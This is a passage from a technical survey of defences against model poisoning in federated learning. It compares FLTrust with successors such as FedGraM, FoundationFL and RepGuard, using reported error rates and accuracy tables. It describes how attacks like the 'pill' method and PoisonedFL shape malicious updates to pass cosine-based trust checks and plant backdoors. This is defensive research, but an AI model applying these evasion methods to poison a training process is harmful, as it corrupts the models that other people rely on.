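In *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), Guo, Wang and colleagues exploit the use of a single cosine to summarise the whole update. Their method strengthens existing attacks by confining them to a tiny part of the network, the "pill", which contains one neuron or channel in most layers. To choose the pill, the attacker picks a random starting point in the first layer and follows the strongest connections to the output.

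The attacker then estimates an honest update by averaging its own clients' normal updates, and overwrites only the parameters in the pill. It gradually cuts the pill's connections to the rest of the network so that honest training interferes less with the poison. Finally, it adjusts the sizes of the two parts so that the whole update has high cosine similarity with honest updates and is close to them.

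An attacker can add a harmful component to an update without greatly reducing its cosine similarity to the server's update. Suppose this component is at right angles to the server's update and makes up 10% of the attacker's update by squared length, while the rest matches the honest estimate. The cosine falls by only about 5%, for instance from 0.41 to 0.39, even though the harmful component is almost a third as long as the whole update.

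When clients had similar data, the Trim attack raised FLTrust's error from 0.107 to 0.109 on its own and to 0.576 with the pill. When clients had different data, the error rose from 0.115 without an attack to 0.517 with the pill. But combining the pill with the Krum attack raised the error only to 0.155 for similar clients, and combining it with reversed updates had almost no effect. Guo and colleagues also found that malicious updates opposed the server's update less if the attacker trained its starting model for longer than honest clients do. This fits the noise example, in which an attacker with more data agrees with the server better than an honest client can.

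Results conflict on how much PoisonedFL, the attack that pushes every parameter in a fixed random direction, harms FLTrust. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, it raised FLTrust's error to almost 90% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mouri and colleagues also ran it with 20% fake clients, and FLTrust's accuracy fell by only about 7 points on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. None of the seven attacks they tried on FLTrust lowered its accuracy by more than 12.3 points on any dataset in their main tests.

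The length of training may explain part of the difference. Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds on MNIST and 255 on CIFAR-10, whereas Xie and colleagues trained for well over 1,000 rounds on MNIST, which gives a steady push more time to add up. Mouri and colleagues also describe PoisonedFL as sensitive to its settings and weaker when there are few clients and all of them take part in every round.

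FLTrust has also done well against ordinary data poisoning in recent work. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies it to federated fine-tuning with ten clients. The attacks almost never succeeded until all ten clients were malicious, when the server had only poisoned updates to choose from. FLTrust did not exclude any client in any round. Malicious clients always had positive scores, because most of what the model learned from their updates was harmless. In one test, half the clients had changed the labels on only 21% of the relevant images, and these clients' average score was 0.285. The defence worked by giving such clients less weight and limiting the length of their updates.

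### Synthetic updates and a test of FLTrust against its successors

Mouri and colleagues argue that the root dataset violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server should not store client data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which also takes its reference direction from a root dataset, replies that the server collects these examples separately and never accesses the clients' private data. That answers the privacy objection, but someone still has to find clean and representative examples. For medical images, that could mean persuading patients to share the kind of data that federated learning was meant to keep in the hospital.

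FoundationFL, which Minghong Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no such data. According to *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the server generates synthetic updates that resemble those it has received, adds them to the real ones, and applies the trimmed mean or the median. The additional updates reduce the variance, which makes outliers easier to remove. But they give the server no new information about the clients' data, so the method is still subject to the limits on every aggregation rule that lacks outside information.

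Wu and colleagues' own defence, FedGraM, needs one example per class. The server runs these examples through each client's model and records the *embeddings*, the vectors of numbers that the model computes just before it chooses a label. A good model gives different classes very different embeddings. The server computes the cosine between every pair of embeddings and takes the norm of the matrix of cosines, a single number. With ten classes, the norm ranges from about 3.2, if all the embeddings are at right angles to each other, to 10, if they all point the same way. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest norms and averages the rest.

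The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients, 10% of them malicious, and data that differ moderately between clients. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Fang and colleagues | Changed labels | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.7% | 38.7% | 71.3% | 48.6% | 18.0% |
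| Trimmed mean | 57.3% | 66.0% | 72.4% | 61.1% | 66.0% |
| FLTrust | 39.4% | 37.0% | 34.7% | 19.1% | 36.9% |
| FoundationFL | 64.0% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 65.1% | 39.5% |
| FedGraM | 72.5% | 73.7% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% |

FLTrust did far worse here than in the tests by Cao and colleagues or by Mouri and colleagues. In the column for changed labels, the attack barely affected plain averaging, but FLTrust still reached only 35%. This suggests that the server's update was probably such a poor guide in this setting that FLTrust would have trained badly even without attackers. The attackers probably weren't getting past its scores.

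FoundationFL improved on the trimmed mean against three of the five attacks but did much worse against min-sum. Against min-sum, the server may have modeled some of its synthetic updates on malicious ones, which would have increased the attackers' share.

FedGraM came first against four of the five attacks and a close second against the fifth, but it discarded many honest models in the process. The server dropped 30% of the models when only 10% of the clients were malicious, so on average at least two thirds of the dropped models were honest. The examples also have to cover all the classes. When they covered only some, FedGraM no longer withstood the min-sum attack on any dataset.

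Wu and colleagues then attacked their own defence. Malicious clients trained their models to push all embeddings apart, ignoring the correct labels, so the models scored very well on FedGraM's measure. When clients had similar data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22%. Replacing the final average with a trimmed mean brought it back to 72%, because these models differ a lot from honest ones. An attacker who also kept each parameter within the honest range would be a harder test of FedGraM with a trimmed mean.

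### More data, local data and other ways to score

*GuardFed* (2025), by Li, Zhou and colleagues, enlarges a small clean dataset with synthetic examples from a generative model. The server trains a reference model on the result, then scores each client by how far its update deviates from the reference and whether the update makes the model treat groups such as men and women differently. It averages only the updates from clients that score above a threshold. The second score is meant to counter attackers who swap the recorded gender or race in their training data, which can make a model unfair without reducing its accuracy much. Synthetic examples can reduce the noise in the server's update, but a generator trained only on office workers' messages is unlikely to produce messages like a nurse's.

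*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) addresses this by computing trust within groups of clients that have similar data. Intermediate servers apply FLTrust to their own groups, and a central server combines the results with methods designed for heterogeneous data. Nurses would then be compared with other nurses. The approach requires suitable reference data for each group, and an attacker can concentrate its clients in one small group, where they have more influence.

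The server can also judge an update by its effect instead of its direction, by applying each update separately and measuring how the model's accuracy changes on a clean validation set. Minghong Fang and colleagues removed harmful updates this way in 2020, but Cao and colleagues note that it was ineffective in many cases. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) points out that an update from an honest client with unusual data may well lower accuracy when applied alone. Its method therefore compares each change in accuracy with the median change in that round and divides the difference by the typical deviation from the median.

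Suppose five updates change the accuracy by +1, 0, −1, −2 and −10 percentage points. A rule that rejects every update that lowers accuracy would discard three of them. The median change is −1 and the typical deviation, after a standard correction, is 1.48. The update that lowers accuracy by 2 points is 0.7 deviations below the median and scores 0.34 out of 1. The one that lowers it by 10 points is 6 deviations below and scores almost zero.

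Accuracy tests still miss backdoors with secret triggers. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) studies backdoors in systems that detect network intrusions. Its defence, RepGuard, compares each client's model with a trusted one on at least 1,024 clean examples, using internal features, output scores and accuracy. It keeps the clients that score highest in this comparison and pulls the average of their updates towards the server's own update. For comparison, the study includes a version that also receives a score for how well the backdoor works, which a real server could compute only if it knew the trigger.

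Other researchers have moved the root data off the server. *FL-OA* (2026) builds on an earlier system in which a third party holds the data and audits the updates. This helps if the server is not allowed to collect examples, but *FL-OA* notes that the third party's data may also differ from the clients'. Wherever the root dataset is kept, it has to be clean, and with only 100 examples, a single wrong label affects 1% of it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset or the company collects it from the internet.
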